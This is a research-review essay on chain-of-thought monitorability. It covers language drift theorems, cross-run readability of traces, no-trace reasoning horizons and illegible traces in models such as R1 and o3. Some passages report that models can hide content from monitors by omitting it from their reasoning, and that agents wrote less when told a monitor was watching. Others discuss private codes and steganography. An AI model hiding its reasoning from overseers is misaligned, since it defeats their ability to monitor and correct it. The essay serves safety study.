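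Shared meaning can also narrow the choice of codes without settling it. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) describes a game in which one agent hints at a card and the other guesses which card it means. Agents with one of the network designs, which could compare the features of hints and guesses, fell into two clusters, broadly according to whether a hint pointed to a similar card or a dissimilar one. Agents from separate runs cooperated almost perfectly within a cluster but scored close to zero across clusters. If runs were split evenly between two such clusters, the average cross-play score would be about half the self-play score, even though each agent could cooperate almost perfectly with half of the agents from other runs.

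At least one large model seems to have a strong tendency to reason in ordinary language. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model, with no intermediate training on demonstrations. It began to divide its work into steps labeled "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, although nothing in its training required that format. In comparisons on 90 competition mathematics problems, its traces were more coherent, more explicit about how each step led to the next, and freer of invented content than those of four strong models. The paper also describes the traces as easy to transfer to other models. So large-scale reinforcement learning doesn't always produce unreadable text. The result is weaker evidence about much harder problems, for which human writing offers fewer examples of how to set out the work.

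### How a trace differs from a message between players

In Lazaridou's referential game, the speaker and listener were separate networks, and each had to adapt to the other. In a reasoning model, the writer and reader share the same weights, so each update changes both at once. This could make a private code easier to establish, because a change in one doesn't have to be followed by a separate change in the other.

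Shared weights could also help words in the trace keep their ordinary meanings. The network that reads "north" in the trace also reads it in the prompt and writes it in the answer. If it swapped the meanings of "north" and "east" everywhere, it would misread the question. To avoid that, it would have to learn one usage for traces and another for everything else, which is possible but more complicated than a swap. Mordatch and Abbeel's agents all used a single policy and still invented a vocabulary, so sharing weights doesn't prevent private codes by itself. But those agents had no other language to preserve, so they are weak evidence about a model that has to go on understanding English.

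The division between writer and reader is also somewhat artificial. A model reads its trace at every step while writing it, so the text before any given sentence could be called the message. A convention might therefore matter only inside the trace. A model could use "marble" for its rejected options over several pages, then state its conclusion in plain English just before answering. Another model given the whole trace would get the right answer without understanding "marble", and would do badly only if it had to take over halfway.

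A Hanabi player needs hints because players can't see their own cards. The reader of a trace, however, can see the whole prompt, so it could in principle work out everything in the trace except the writer's arbitrary choices, such as which option to try first. The trace saves the reader that computation. A capable outsider can do the same computation and use the results to break a private code. In the robot example, an outsider who can follow the turns can work out the heading at the halfway point and compare it with the word in the trace. After doing this for three different headings, the outsider knows the entire code, because only one word and one heading are left. The outsider must be able to solve at least some of the problems, so this method is least useful when the model is much more capable than its overseer.

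Overseers also have an advantage over partners in zero-shot coordination, who have no data on one another's behaviour, as *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes. A developer can study millions of a model's traces before relying on a monitor to read them. A code that a monitor can't read at first may therefore be harmless once someone has studied it, though the study has to start again if further training changes the code.

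Finally, a model continuing its own trace uses more than the words. As a transformer generates text, the software stores the internal results that each layer computed for earlier tokens, and later steps use them. These results depend only on the weights and the text, so a copy of the same model could recompute them, but a different model would compute different results from the same text. A trace can therefore help the model that wrote it for reasons unrelated to what the words mean.

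*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer competition mathematics questions immediately, without a trace. Its accuracy was 77% after a correction for guessing. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contain no information about the answer, so the gain probably came from the extra computing time. The same addition raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions by about 4 points and lowered it on one set of numerical questions about strategic scheming.

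If a model used part of its trace in this way, another model might gain nothing from reading it, as with a private code. A low cross-reading score alone can't distinguish the two cases, but replacing the words with neutral ones would help.

### Reasoning without a written trace

A model has less use for any code, private or public, if it can solve the problem without writing. Suppose the model in the robot example can track the first half of the turns internally on a share q of the problems, and has to guess the heading on the rest. Without a trace, it is right with probability q + (1 − q)/4. A working code raises this to 1, a gain of 0.75(1 − q). The gain is 0.75 if the model can never track the turns internally, but only 0.075 if it can do so on 90% of the problems. Establishing a code then increases the reward in training by only a tenth as much.

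Unwritten reasoning also makes cross-reading scores harder to interpret. A reader from another run may have the same internal ability and answer with its own result whenever it has one. With q at 0.9, such a reader scores 0.925 on average even if its code has nothing in common with the writer's. To measure what the trace contributes, an experimenter has to subtract the reader's score without it.

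*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and others, measures how much models can do without a trace. The researchers gave 43 sets of problems to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and used prompts and output-format restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing first. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people typically take on problems that the model solves half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days).

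The figure of three minutes is approximate because some of the human times were measured and others were estimated by a language model. Ward and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on human times, the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's older o3-mini model needed to solve the same problem. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve problems that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. Ward and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, partly because reasoning models are not used to answering immediately and might do better with other prompts. The results concern what models can do without written reasoning, but some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

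GPT-6 Astra did much better than this trend predicted. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports its results on 37 of the problem sets. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, it scored 55% without a trace, while GPT-5.5 scored 1%. It also made no errors on chains of up to ten look-ups, in which each look-up depends on the result of the one before. A weaker model would have to write down intermediate results like these. GPT-6 Astra remained poor at some number puzzles, solving 31% of the sudoku problems and 15% of the KenKen problems.

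Astra's time horizon is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and there were too few long problems to show where it would begin to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer problems gave 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Overall, they judged that the horizon lies between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve some of the imaginary problems, and that the data supported only a figure above 8 minutes. The objection is fair, since the estimate depends largely on that assumption. But even 8 minutes is more than twice the horizon of GPT-5.5, and longer than the 7 minutes or so that Ward and colleagues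 had projected for 2028.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump in the tests that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2026. The figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take those students about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and they apply only to mathematics, where models may be unusually good at working internally.

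In November 2026, OpenAI reported that lowering a pretrained model's perplexity makes the models trained from it better at reasoning without a trace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models better, and unwritten reasoning improves as a by-product. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is strongly correlated with better reasoning without a trace.

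OpenAI also found that some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning. According to a press report that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing a token. Looping allows a longer chain of computation between tokens. This weakens the argument that long calculations have to pass through the trace, because that argument assumes a fixed number of layers per token.

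Models still need the trace on the hardest tasks. Ward and colleagues compare their trend with an earlier one for software tasks that models completed with a trace. In that earlier trend, the time horizon doubled about every 182 days, roughly twice as fast as in theirs. They attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. If both trends had continued, models would have relied on their traces for a growing share of the work on the longest tasks they could do, and conventions in those traces would have mattered more. Astra's results suggest that unwritten reasoning may now be catching up. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe the model already does less of its reasoning in visible text.

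Because a model can reason without writing everything down, it can also hide something from a monitor by leaving it out of the trace, which is easier than using a code. The institute's researchers told models to omit particular content from their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones, 凤凰网 reports. The recent models still had trouble omitting the content consistently over traces of tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

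## What rewarding only the final answer does to the trace

Sullivan and Koller's paper on language drift proves three theorems about how far a model can move from human language when only its final answer earns reward. It also reports thirty training runs on small models. The theorems concern a broader property than readability. The runs are more directly relevant to private conventions, because models from separate runs had to read one another's traces.

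### Drift as distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q over possible texts t, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ P(t) · ln(P(t) / Q(t))

To compute the divergence, one takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of each text's probability under P to its probability under Q, then averages these logarithms, weighting each text by its probability under P. The result is measured in nats, and it is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

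Suppose people mark a ruled-out option with "no" 90% of the time and with "out" 10% of the time, while a model uses each word half the time. With people as P and the model as Q, the KL divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51 nats, so the order matters.

In the definition of drift, P(z, y | x) is the probability that human language assigns to trace z and answer y after prompt x, and π(z, y | x) is the model's probability for the same pair. The drift of the model is the expected divergence over human prompts:

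LD(π) = E[ D( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

Nobody can compute P for real text, so the paper treats it as fixed but unknown.

Because human language comes first in the formula, drift mostly measures how far the model has stopped writing what people write, and is much less sensitive to new things the model has started writing. A model that wrote exactly as people do half the time, and in an unreadable code the other half, would have a drift of only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. A model that nearly always solved a given problem with the same clear paragraph could have a much higher drift, because it would rarely produce the many other things people write.

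Drift also covers the answer as well as the trace. By a standard identity, it splits into two parts:

LD(π) = E[ D( P(z | x) ‖ π(z | x) ) ] + E[ D( P(y | x, z) ‖ π(y | x, z) ) ]

The left-hand part compares the traces, and the right-hand part compares the answers that follow a given human trace. As a model drifts, either part can grow while the other stays at zero.

### The three theorems

The proofs assume that the vocabulary and the texts are finite, and that human language, the demonstrations and the models all give every possible text at least a tiny probability. Sullivan and Koller represent a reinforcement learning run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, and a supervised run as any sequence whose cross-entropy on the demonstrations never rises. Neither definition refers to a particular learning algorithm.

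Theorem 1 is that drift under reinforcement learning has no upper limit. Whatever the starting model and the problems, and however large a number one names, some permitted run ends with more drift than that. The proof takes the trace that people would be least likely to write for each prompt. It then imagines a perfect model, π*, that always writes this trace and follows it with the right answer, and mixes π* with the starting model π₀:

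πₙ = (1/(n + 1)) · π₀ + (n/(n + 1)) · π*

The mixture earns at least as much reward as π₀, so a step from π₀ to πₙ counts as a run. As n grows, the probability of every trace except the strange one approaches zero, and drift rises without limit. If the starting model wrote exactly as people do, the drift would be about ln(n + 1). When n is 99, that drift would be about 4.6 nats, and the model would write the strange trace 99% of the time.

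The reward therefore doesn't rule out such a model. But the run in the proof moves directly from the starting model to the mixture, and a real learning algorithm may never get close to that mixture. The paper states that RLVR permits drift but does not in itself cause it.

By Theorem 2, drift under supervised fine-tuning does have a finite limit. The cross-entropy on the demonstrations equals their entropy, which is fixed, plus the KL divergence of the model from them. So if the cross-entropy never rises, the model never gets further from the demonstrations than it was at the start. The demonstrations are a fixed distance from human language, so the model can't get arbitrarily far from human language either. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so most of the proof bounds the extra terms.

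This limit can be too high to offer much protection. It grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the demonstrations, and the ratio for a text is the product of the ratios for its words. If each word of a 100-word text is half as likely in the demonstrations as in human language, the ratio for the whole text is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Sullivan and Koller note that a supervised run may drift more in practice than a reinforcement learning run on the same task. If the demonstrations come from a model that already writes strangely, supervised fine-tuning will also teach that strangeness.

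Theorem 3 is that any limit on drift also limits reward. For every limit ε there is a looser limit δ that allows a higher expected reward R:

max { R(π) : LD(π) ≤ δ } > max { R(π) : LD(π) ≤ ε }

A perfect model always gives the right answer, so it assigns zero probability to the wrong answers that people sometimes give, which makes its drift infinite. Mixing a little of this model into the best model within the limit ε increases the reward. No model within the limit can earn more than the best one, so the mixture must exceed the limit. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers training models at the frontier can't make traces easier to monitor without harming performance.

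### What Theorem 3 implies for readable traces

The drift in Theorem 3 can come entirely from the answers, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. Suppose people answer a problem correctly 60% of the time. A model writes every trace with the same probability as people do, but answers correctly 99.9% of the time. Suppose also that people's mistakes are slips at the very end, so that the traces give no clue to who will be wrong. The drift is

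0.6 · ln(0.6/0.999) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.001) ≈ 2.1 nats

If the model's accuracy rises to 99.9999%, the drift is about 4.9 nats, slightly more than for the model that writes the strangest possible trace 99% of the time. Each tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.9 nats, so the drift can grow without limit while the traces stay the same.

The same figures show that a limit on drift can have little effect on accuracy. A limit of 2.1 nats allows 99.9% accuracy here, and raising it to 4.9 nats adds less than 0.1 percentage points. The paper doesn't establish how quickly reward rises with permitted drift, which it says probably depends on the task.

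Sullivan and Koller reply that a change in the answers alone is still language drift. They consider a task so hard that human traces mostly lead to wrong answers. A model that kept writing such traces but gave the right answers would produce incorrect reasoning followed by correct conclusions. They argue that the interpretation of those traces would then have shifted far from their original meaning.

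This is a fair point about a model that copies people's mistaken reasoning, because a monitor could follow each step of such a trace and still be misled about how the model reached its answer. But a model can also gain reward by writing only what people write when they get the problem right. In the 60% example, a model that writes correct human solutions 99.9% of the time and incorrect ones otherwise, with the same variety as people within each group, again drifts by 2.1 nats. Every trace is still one that a person might have written, and every word keeps its ordinary meaning.

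No model can reach 99.9% accuracy in this example with less drift, because a model that accurate must differ from people by at least 2.1 nats on correctness alone. So by the paper's own measure, a model can gain reward with the least possible drift while writing ordinary human reasoning. The theorem alone doesn't prove that a readable trace lowers reward. If people solve a problem only one time in a thousand, a model that reproduces their successes 99.9% of the time drifts by about 6.9 nats, but its traces are still readable.

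A real model might fail to find such traces, or might learn a private notation more easily. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. Sullivan and Koller mention one relevant result, in which DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language made traces more readable but lowered performance. They did not test Theorem 3 in their own runs.

### Thirty training runs on school maths

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with written solutions. All three were base models, with no training beyond pretraining. They chose weak models so that easy problems, which have human solutions to use in the supervised control, could stand in for the hard, unfamiliar ones that leading models face.

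For reinforcement learning, the researchers used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The model made 64 or 128 attempts at each problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The reward depended only on the final answer, and each attempt could be up to 256 tokens long. The supervised runs trained the models on the written solutions instead. The researchers tuned the settings for each model and method, then ran each combination with five random seeds, for a total of thirty runs.

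The two methods left the models with different accuracies, which could have affected readability on its own. The researchers therefore made each comparison twice, once with the best version from every run and once with versions matched for accuracy.

They predicted that drift would appear mainly when the task was novel, meaning the model couldn't solve it with behaviour it already had. In behaviour sharpening, by contrast, training makes existing successful behaviour more frequent. To distinguish the two cases, they used a quirk of base models, which answer a question and then invent and answer more questions. The scoring program checked only the last answer, so a model that got its first answer right could earn most of the reward just by learning to stop after it.

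Untrained Qwen got 41% of the problems right with its first answer but then went on to give others, and it got another 20% right with its last answer. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to 79%, and about two-thirds of that gain came from learning to stop after the first answer. Counting both first and last answers, untrained Llama got only 8% of the problems right and untrained Gemma 3%. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 23% and 12%, which Sullivan and Koller regard as a clear sign of new behaviour. Supervised training raised Llama to 32%, Gemma to 24% and Qwen to 63%.

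To measure readability, the researchers cut each trace off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. A reader saw the partial trace without the question and guessed the answer. The guess counted if it matched the writer's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The outside readers were three small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The researchers averaged their scores as a rough stand-in for human language, because they thought three different models were unlikely to have drifted in the same way.

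The table gives the area under the curve of the difference between the two training methods across the cut-off points. A negative number means the reinforcement learning traces were harder to read than the supervised ones. "Sibling runs" are the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method.

| Writer | Outside readers, best versions | Outside readers, matched accuracy | Sibling runs, best versions | Sibling runs, matched accuracy |
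|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The results for outside readers fit the prediction. Llama's and Gemma's traces became harder to read under reinforcement learning than under supervised training, but Qwen's did not. Sullivan and Koller think Gemma changed less than Llama because it failed so often. When every attempt in a group fails, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

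The evidence that novelty caused the difference is weaker. The task was familiar to only one of the three models, and that model also differs from the others in size and pretraining. The test for novelty relies on low accuracy before training, which doesn't show that the models lacked the necessary behaviour. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up with and overtook the versions trained by reinforcement learning. Llama's accuracy could therefore have risen from 8% to 23% because training made rare successes more common. Training one model on both a familiar and an unfamiliar task would be a better test.

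The supervised control also had an advantage because its models had been trained to write in the style of GSM8K's solutions, and the instruction-tuned readers may have seen many solutions in a similar style. Some of the gap could therefore reflect the readers' familiarity with that style.

The traces that Sullivan and Koller print are more often odd than hard to understand. In one problem, Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has two fewer. A Llama model writes "2 - 25 = 23", which is wrong, but its final answer of 23 is correct. In another, Lily made 50 friends, Amy made 20 more than Lily, and a Gemma model has to find how many they made altogether. It writes that Lily's total is 50 + 50 = 100, then adds 20 to get the correct answer, 120. Perhaps "Lily's total" had come to mean both girls' friends combined, before adding Amy's extra 20.

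These could be small conventions about the order of a subtraction or the meaning of a label. But a supervised Gemma model also wrote "10 - 15 = 5", so small models make such mistakes without reinforcement learning.

The researchers checked whether the models used their traces. In nearly all the runs, the probability of the model's answer rose as it received more of its own trace. Replacing the trace with one of similar length from another problem sharply lowered that probability, by an average of 0.69 in one Llama run and 0.90 in one Qwen run. This argues against the idea that the traces helped only by giving the models more computing time. It doesn't show that the models relied on any particular odd phrase, because a trace from another problem also contains the wrong numbers.

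### Whether separate runs drift in different directions

Sullivan and Koller conclude that each reinforcement learning run of Llama and Gemma developed its own linguistic behaviour, even though all runs of a given model started from the same weights and used the same data. If so, a developer couldn't rely on a second, separately trained copy of a model to monitor the first.

The table gives the results for sibling runs reading one another's traces. The claim that the runs drifted in different directions is an inference from the lower scores of Llama and Gemma after reinforcement learning.

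The inference is uncertain because the test didn't measure how well a model reads its own partial traces. The paper calls the test "self-legibility", but the readers were always other runs. In the terms used for cooperative games, it measured cross-play but not self-play. Suppose sibling runs guess a Llama model's answer from half a trace 30% of the time. If the model itself could do so 60% of the time, the trace would contain something that only its writer could use. If the model also managed only 30%, the half-trace would contain little information about the answer, and there would be no sign of a private convention.

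The printed traces make this second possibility plausible. After reinforcement learning, a Llama model solving a problem about DVD sales restates how many customers there were and how many bought one DVD before it starts calculating. The supervised model starts calculating in its first sentence. A reader who sees only the first half of each trace therefore learns less about the answer from the one that begins with restatement. If all five runs had learned to restate the problem first, their traces would have changed in the same way, and the models would still have scored low when reading one another's traces.

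All five supervised runs also learned from the same written solutions, so one would expect them to read one another's traces well. After reinforcement learning, the Llama and Gemma runs were less mutually readable than the supervised runs. They may have developed different habits, or they may only have never learned the ones in the written solutions.

Qwen shows the largest effect in the table, but in the opposite direction. Its runs were much better at reading one another's traces after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even when the researchers matched the versions for accuracy. We would expect this if all the runs had stayed close to the same starting model. The result also means that outcome-only reward doesn't always make separate runs diverge.

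Adding the missing score would take little work, since the models and the test already exist. It would be even more informative to look for a usage that the model from one run interprets correctly and models from sibling runs misinterpret, as Hu and colleagues did with colour hints in Hanabi. So far, the finding is good evidence of a loss of mutual readability in two small models, but weaker evidence that each run developed its own conventions.

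### Why most visible traces are still close to English

Most of the traces that outsiders can see are still fairly close to English, which is surprising in heavily trained models if outcome-only reward leaves the trace free. Reinforcement learning may be too weak to move a model far from its pretraining, or a new language may bring little benefit. Stronger training on harder problems should make traces stranger if the first explanation is right, but need not if the second is.

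Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give the most precise account of why training might stay near its starting point. A model that learns from its own attempts can reinforce only what it already writes from time to time. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward leads to the perfect model that is closest in KL divergence to the starting one. When nothing else restricts the model, that closest solution is the starting model with its failures removed:

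π†(z, y | x) ∝ π₀(z, y | x) if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so training doesn't change the relative probability of two successful attempts. Suppose a model writes a plain trace 95% of the time and a coded one 5% of the time. If the two succeed equally often, the coded trace's share stays at 5% after training. If the coded trace succeeds twice as often, its share rises only to about 10%. But if the coded trace always works and the plain one works 1% of the time, the coded trace's share rises to 84%. A code that starts out rare therefore needs a much higher success rate than plain reasoning to become the more common trace, and a gap that large is most likely on problems where ordinary reasoning nearly always fails.

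The formula also gives the distance the model has to move. If it starts with success probability s, the closest model that always succeeds is ln(1/s) nats away, with the divergence taken from the trained model to the starting one. This is about 0.5 nats for a success rate of 61%, 2.5 nats for 8% and 13.8 nats for one in a million. Harder tasks therefore require more movement even from the most conservative training, which fits the hypothesis about novel tasks. They don't require a change of language, since the model could succeed by writing its rare successful English traces more often.

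In experiments on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with a right-or-wrong reward and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning changed the model less than supervised fine-tuning did. A toy experiment closer to the problem of conventions trained a small network to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so "2" and "6" were equally good answers to an 8. Reinforcement learning tended to keep the network close to the answers it already favoured, while supervised training pulled it towards whatever arbitrary labels the researchers had chosen.

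This need not contradict the Llama and Gemma results, in which reinforcement learning made traces harder to read than supervised training did, because the studies consider different kinds of distance. Shenfeld and colleagues measure how far a model moves from its starting point, whereas Sullivan and Koller are interested in how far its traces are from human language. Supervised training on clear human solutions can move a model a long way from its starting point and make its traces easier to read.

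The idealised theorem also leaves out luck. Real training uses a limited number of attempts, so one of two equally good wordings may succeed more often at first by chance and so become more common, as a lever does in the lever game. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know how their findings carry over to frontier models.

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 also found that reinforcement learning changes little of what a model writes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to the next token before and after training. They were almost the same at more than 80% of positions, and in some cases at more than 98%. The changes were more widespread under less constrained methods such as DAPO, which could even override the base model's confident predictions. But a private convention wouldn't need many tokens. In a 1,000-token trace, 2% is 20 tokens, enough to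 use "marble" for a rejected option 20 times.

Yue and colleagues measured a base model's perplexity on the traces of its trained version. These traces were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own traces. A word with an arbitrary new meaning should be harder to predict, at least when it first appears. But the comparison covered only two competition problems, with sixteen responses each, and the researchers left open whether much longer training would change their overall findings. Sullivan and Koller cite later work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training on unfamiliar tasks did produce new behaviour.

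Traces can also drift towards the pretraining data instead of away from it. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) trained multilingual models on maths problems translated into Chinese, Korean or Ukrainian. During training, the models' reasoning reverted to the language that dominated their pretraining, even when the prompt was in another language. A Ukrainian user might no longer be able to follow the trace, but it would contain no private convention.

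In *the unintelligibility is ours*, the LessWrong writer 1a3orn argues from human experience that a new language has little to offer, asking whether anyone has ever invented one to solve a problem that wasn't about language. Lojban, a constructed language meant to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones, has not featured in important scientific discoveries. People solving hard problems do invent notation, as the inventors of calculus did, but they add it to a language they already have. Private conventions in reasoning traces could be similarly small additions, so the argument is stronger against a whole new language than against a few opaque labels.

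The post also examines traces from DeepSeek V3.2 on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model's writing became more clipped as a trace went on, and it shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the way people write hurried notes, rather than inventing an efficient code because its training had penalised long traces. "Dog" is one token for this model and "Dg" is two, and one abbreviated passage came to 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. One trace also contains a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, which is a typical slip for someone typing Chinese phonetically but an unlikely feature of an invented code.

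Critics replied under the post that the meanings of words can drift even when this brings no benefit, since nothing in the reward prevents it. 1a3orn agrees that this is a separate possibility which the post doesn't argue against, but thinks it unlikely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether pretraining keeps meanings stable when the reward doesn't depend on them. The idealised theorem suggests that it does, but doesn't account for chance.

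The traces of released models can't settle this, because few of those models were trained only on outcomes. DeepSeek V3.2 was rewarded for keeping to one language, in addition to the length penalty. Many models also learn from supervised examples before reinforcement learning, often including traces from earlier models. One commenter under *the unintelligibility is ours* suggests this may be enough to keep traces readable during later training. Another thinks developers have put direct or indirect pressure on the traces, and that meanings would drift without it.

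The first commenter objects that the second position is hard to test if every readable trace can be attributed to hidden pressure. This is a reasonable objection, but the worry behind the position is also reasonable, since developers seldom publish everything that shaped a trace. Among models trained without a supervised stage, Ring-Zero's traces stayed coherent, while those from the Llama and Gemma runs became harder for others to read. The Llama and Gemma models were roughly a thousand times smaller than Ring-Zero, and no one has yet run the same cross-reading test on models of both sizes.

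## Strange language observed in the traces of large models

Sullivan and Koller could compare five runs of the same small model, but AI companies usually release one finished version of a large model and keep most of its raw traces private. The evidence about large models therefore consists mainly of passages that someone found odd. Any such passage could be shorthand, a private convention, a hidden code or text with no function, and some of the best-known cases seem to combine more than one of these.

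### Mixed languages

The first widely discussed case was R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, without demonstrations. R1-Zero became good at hard maths problems, but its traces were difficult to read and often mixed languages. For the next version, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the pretrained model on readable traces before reinforcement learning. A commenter under *the unintelligibility is ours* cites this step as evidence that outcome-based training alone doesn't keep traces legible.

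If a Chinese word in an English sentence has its dictionary meaning, anyone who knows both languages can follow it. Mixing languages in this way is closer to shorthand than to a private convention.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model for programming, shows a similar pattern. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, which suggests they served as shorthand. But they were more common in repetitive loops, where they may have had no function.

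### A survey of fourteen models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared the traces of 14 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded each trace, giving higher scores to less legible text. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, producing three traces per question. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder.

R1-Zero had an average score of 4.59, R1 had 4.30, and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 3.78. All three often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words, then returned to coherent prose in their final answers. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. Among models trained in the same way, the traces of larger ones tended to be harder to read, and traces became less legible as questions got harder.

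To test whether the illegible parts helped, Jose cut traces off at a threshold of legibility and had the model answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the missing text was useful, but the strange words in it may not have been, because the cut also removed computing time and any readable working that came later. Replacing only the strange words with neutral ones would have isolated their effect.

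Jose considered several explanations, including steganography (hiding messages in ordinary-looking text) and "vestigial" tokens, which training reinforced only because they happened to appear in successful attempts. Steganography seems unlikely for gibberish on science questions, because hiding the reasoning there would serve no obvious purpose and gibberish attracts attention.

### The objection to the R1 results

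The forum post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) argues that much of R1's gibberish came from a fault in how one company was running the model. R1's weights are public, and several companies host copies of it. Jose had used R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to such hosts, and the requests went to a host called Targon. For the post, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code and questions with a different host, Novita.

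| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

In the rerun, no trace scored above 5 and only three scored 5. GPT-4o's explanation for one of these scores cited chemical notation that might confuse readers who didn't know SMILES, a standard way to write a molecule's structure as a line of text. SMILES is a convention that chemists everywhere can read, so a grader that penalises it is partly measuring how specialised the subject is.

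The original traces contain passages such as "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot Answer is". nostalgebraist calls such text "token soup" because the tokens look almost randomly chosen, and says that badly configured copies of R1 also produce it in their final answers. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts had rounded the model's weights to the same precision, so rounding doesn't explain the difference.

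The accuracy results also suggest that the original host was at fault. On the questions with the least legible original traces, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it selects questions on which the original host had done badly, and a second attempt with the same host might also have gone better. The overall difference in wrong answers, about 11 percentage points, doesn't have this problem.

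The change of host is even better evidence about private conventions than the accuracy figures. If R1 had learned a convention in training, it would be stored in the model's weights and should appear wherever those weights run properly. Most of the gibberish disappeared when the host changed, so it was probably meaningless damage caused by the original host.

Jose replied that the objection was convincing and that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims. Jose also mentioned other feedback that the grader had scored some legible traces poorly because they were hard to follow. Jose still thinks the experiments show that models get some use out of illegible reasoning, and expects, without much confidence, that results for the Qwen family, which includes QwQ, will depend less on the host.

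Jose pointed out that illegible text might be better than no text, even if clear reasoning would have been better than both. nostalgebraist agreed, and had meant only that the gibberish was no better than legible reasoning. In one of Jose's experiments, with 100 traces for each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with correctness. On many individual questions, more legible traces were correct more often or less often than less legible ones, but some such differences would appear by chance among 100 questions.

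The objection also casts doubt on R1-Zero's score, which was only slightly higher than R1's. R1's score fell by nearly half when the host changed. R1-Zero did mix languages, but this survey can't show how much of its other strange text came from training.

### The recurring words in OpenAI's models

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, documents unusual vocabulary in the traces of OpenAI's o3. A faulty host can't explain these traces, because OpenAI runs the model itself. The paper compares the frequency of words in the traces with their frequency in web text from 2017. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces, according to a commenter on the post *the unintelligibility is ours*. "Illusions", "vantage", "marinade" and "disclaim" were also much more common than usual. 1a3orn, who wrote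 the post, had suspected that researchers were publishing only the strangest traces, but accepted after seeing the figures that the words are very common.

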